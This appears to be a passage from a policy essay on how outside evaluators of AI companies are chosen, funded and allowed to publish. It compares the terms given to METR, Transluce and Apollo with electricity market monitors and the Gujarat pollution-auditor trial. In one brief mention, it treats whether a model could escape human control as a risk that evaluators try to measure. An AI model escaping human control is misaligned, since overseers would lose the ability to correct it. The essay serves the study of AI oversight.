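Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of an agreement with OpenAI. The table compares the agreement's terms with METR's at Anthropic and an electricity monitor's.

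| Term | Electricity monitor | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Usually the operator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Basis for access | FERC's rule and the tariff | Anthropic's voluntary commitment | A six-week agreement |
| Limits of access | Complete access to market databases | About the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and records, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
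| Who pays | The operator, with customers' money | METR seeks donations and gets free model use from AI companies | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who controls the report | The monitor | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Who outside management can see confidential findings | FERC | No regulator has a general right to them | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

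The evaluators may be better off than electricity monitors in how they are funded. Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for its research and evaluations. A company that doesn't pay an evaluator can't threaten to stop paying it, but it can still refuse access, which would leave the evaluator with little to report.

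Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then the board committee, or directly to the committee. This resembles an electricity monitor's reporting line to its operator's board. The committee also receives the full report. But Transluce has nobody outside OpenAI's organization to appeal to, whereas PJM's monitor can take a budget dispute to FERC.

### What the evaluators can publish

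Under the agreement announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The terms were looser for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

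A committee of Britain's House of Commons tried to get the unredacted report, but on December 4 Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it. White (2026) said in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

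That reason may well be sound, but an electricity monitor can show FERC a company's secret fuel contracts, so at least one public body can check the monitor's conclusions. A similar rule for AI companies would let at least one regulator see their secrets while still keeping them from competitors.

Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one of them. This is like letting a monitor inspect a power plant but report on it only after the plant starts selling to the public.

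Apollo Research has a different restriction. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful because it at least lets readers be suspicious when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

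The evaluators also have limited contact with OpenAI's employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

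A list of approved employees seriously limits a monitor, because the company may leave off the people most worth talking to. Bowring's complaint against PJM reached FERC partly because he could describe the pressure on his staff without first asking PJM to confirm his account.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a statistic that is merely embarrassing. Under PJM's settlement, nobody can delay the monitor's work for either reason.

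### Criticism by invitation

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR couldn't be a real check on Anthropic (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges says that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

For its report on agents inside four companies, METR let each company withdraw without public notice until that company approved the use of its information. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

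Still, METR has criticized Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no."

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

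These reviews are good evidence that an invited evaluator can disagree with its host, but weaker evidence of what would happen if more were at stake, since METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times. When the Midwest's operator tried to stop paying for its monitor's unwelcome work on power lines, FERC enforced the tariff, a protection METR does not have.

### Private verifiers that companies choose

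One way to replace these voluntary agreements is a market of licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and that competition would give private regulators a reason to invent better methods.

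Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies that the government authorized and oversaw would certify developers. In return, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a similar system of "independent verification organizations," which would check companies against goals set by the government.

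A goal for Hilltop's pricing agent might be that customers pay no more than 5 percent above a competitive price. The verifier would decide how to test this, perhaps with the audit that Hartline and colleagues designed, and would not certify agents that failed.

The obvious objection is that a developer hiring its own verifier could choose the one that asked the fewest questions, so strict verifiers would lose business. Accounting had this problem with Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting than for the audit, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

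Supporters of private verifiers reply that the government would license them and could take the license away. Whether that is enough depends on how often the government checks their work and how much a verifier stands to lose. A dishonest pass is profitable on average when:

chance of losing the client by failing it × value of the client > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a verifier would earn $10 million in future profit by keeping a developer as a client, and failing the developer would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. An honest failing verdict then costs the verifier $5 million on average. If the government rechecks one verdict in ten and always catches a false pass when it rechecks one, the penalty for a false pass has to exceed $50 million to deter the verifier.

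A verifier with ten clients worth $10 million each would lose $100 million if it lost its license, which is enough to keep it honest. A verifier with only one such client would lose $10 million, which is not enough. The threat therefore works best on large verifiers, but they are also the hardest for a government to close. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained to audit most big companies.

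In 2025 California's Senate considered SB 813, which would have given private bodies a role in certifying AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. It didn't become law that year. An earlier version of California's frontier AI law would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the law in September 2025. The companies' recent commitments to outside evaluation are voluntary, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

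### Supervision by a public body

Government employees could also do the monitoring. Peter Wills of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, examines this approach in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). As in banking, a supervisor has broad powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to respond. This would suit a technology that changes faster than lawmakers can write rules. The company wouldn't choose its supervisor, and the supervisor could demand the evidence that Anthropic refused to give the House of Commons committee.

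Public supervisors can also be too slow. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings about problems at the bank, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. They had access and legal powers but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems in other industries and concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive safety tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle more routine work, such as checking a company's security and management, under public oversight. In a large jurisdiction, the public bodies might need hundreds of employees.

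An agent monitor's work would fall on both sides of this division. Counting how often agents pass over cheaper offers is fairly routine, but reading Maya's conversations to find out why is not.

### A levy and an appointed monitor

In a third design, closer to the electricity model, a regulator would appoint an outside firm as monitor, and a levy on developers, marketplaces and payment companies would pay for it. FERC already recovers its own costs from the industries it regulates, so there is precedent for making companies pay for an overseer they don't choose.

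Suppose the monitor has 60 employees and costs $18 million a year, and agents make purchases worth $40 billion. The levy would be 0.045 percent, or about 8 cents on Maya's $184 grinder. The regulator should set the monitor's budget first and calculate the levy from it. If the percentage were fixed, the monitor's income would rise whenever agents made more purchases, which would give it a reason to avoid findings that might discourage customers from using agents.

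The monitor's contract could follow PJM's settlement, which set a six-year term and allowed dismissal only with the regulator's approval. The regulator could also reject a budget cut that looked like retaliation.

As in Texas, this arrangement would protect the monitor from the companies better than from the regulator that appointed it. The law could strengthen its protection from the regulator by requiring the monitor to publish its reports on a fixed schedule and letting it send them directly to lawmakers.

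Congress or a state would have to create the levy and the regulator's power to appoint the monitor. Until then, a marketplace could hire a monitor on similar terms for its own sellers, but it could decline to renew the contract.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants, about half of them randomly assigned to it.

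The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (air pollution such as soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

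Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference wasn't just due to the new system attracting more honest people.

The plants also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile of the original distribution to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the plants that polluted most and had the most reason to fear the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

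### What the trial supports for AI monitors

The trial is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their verifiers without further checks. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants in the new system got all of them, so a law that copied only the central pool might have a much smaller effect.

Some of an agent monitor's work would be fairly easy to repeat. If a verifier reported that Maya's agent passed over cheaper offers in 2 percent of purchases, a second team could run the same query or make test purchases. A claim that a model is unlikely to escape human control would be much harder to recheck. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. The trial therefore applies better to monitoring market conduct than to most of what METR and Apollo do.

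Random assignment would also work less well with only a few large developers and perhaps a handful of qualified monitors. Each developer would soon know all the monitors, and each monitor might see the secrets of several competing developers. Even so, a monitor could report a problem without worrying that the developer would choose someone else next year.

The Gujarat trial is less relevant to METR and Transluce, which don't depend on fees from the companies they assess. Their main weakness is that the companies control access, and paying the monitors from a central pool wouldn't change that. The plants in Gujarat already had to let auditors in. AI companies would need a similar duty to admit monitors before changing who pays could do much good.

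### Finding people without ties to the companies

Even a well-designed law would need people to carry it out, and many people who understand advanced AI models have worked for the companies that make them or know people who work there. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

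Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These rules cover money and jobs better than friendships, which are harder to define and probably impossible to ban in such a small field.

Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI raises a different kind of conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable for safety, but a firm that its client might buy is a poor choice for a public watchdog. An AI version of FERC's ethics standards should therefore cover takeover offers as well as shareholdings.

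Money is another limit. METR (2025) sought donations in late 2025 and said that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. An AI company can spend far more than that on a single team, and can hire away evaluators who impress it. A levy would let a monitor pay better, though probably not as well as the companies.

The shortage should be less severe for a monitor that focuses on markets. Checking whether three shops' prices rise together takes economists, statisticians and people who can read a database, and many of them have worked for competition authorities, banks or electricity monitors rather than AI companies. The monitor would still need some AI specialists to rerun agents and interpret their logs. It could require staff to wait a year or two after leaving a developer before working on that developer's cases, assign two people to each sensitive case, and have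 a second team recheck a sample of the conclusions.
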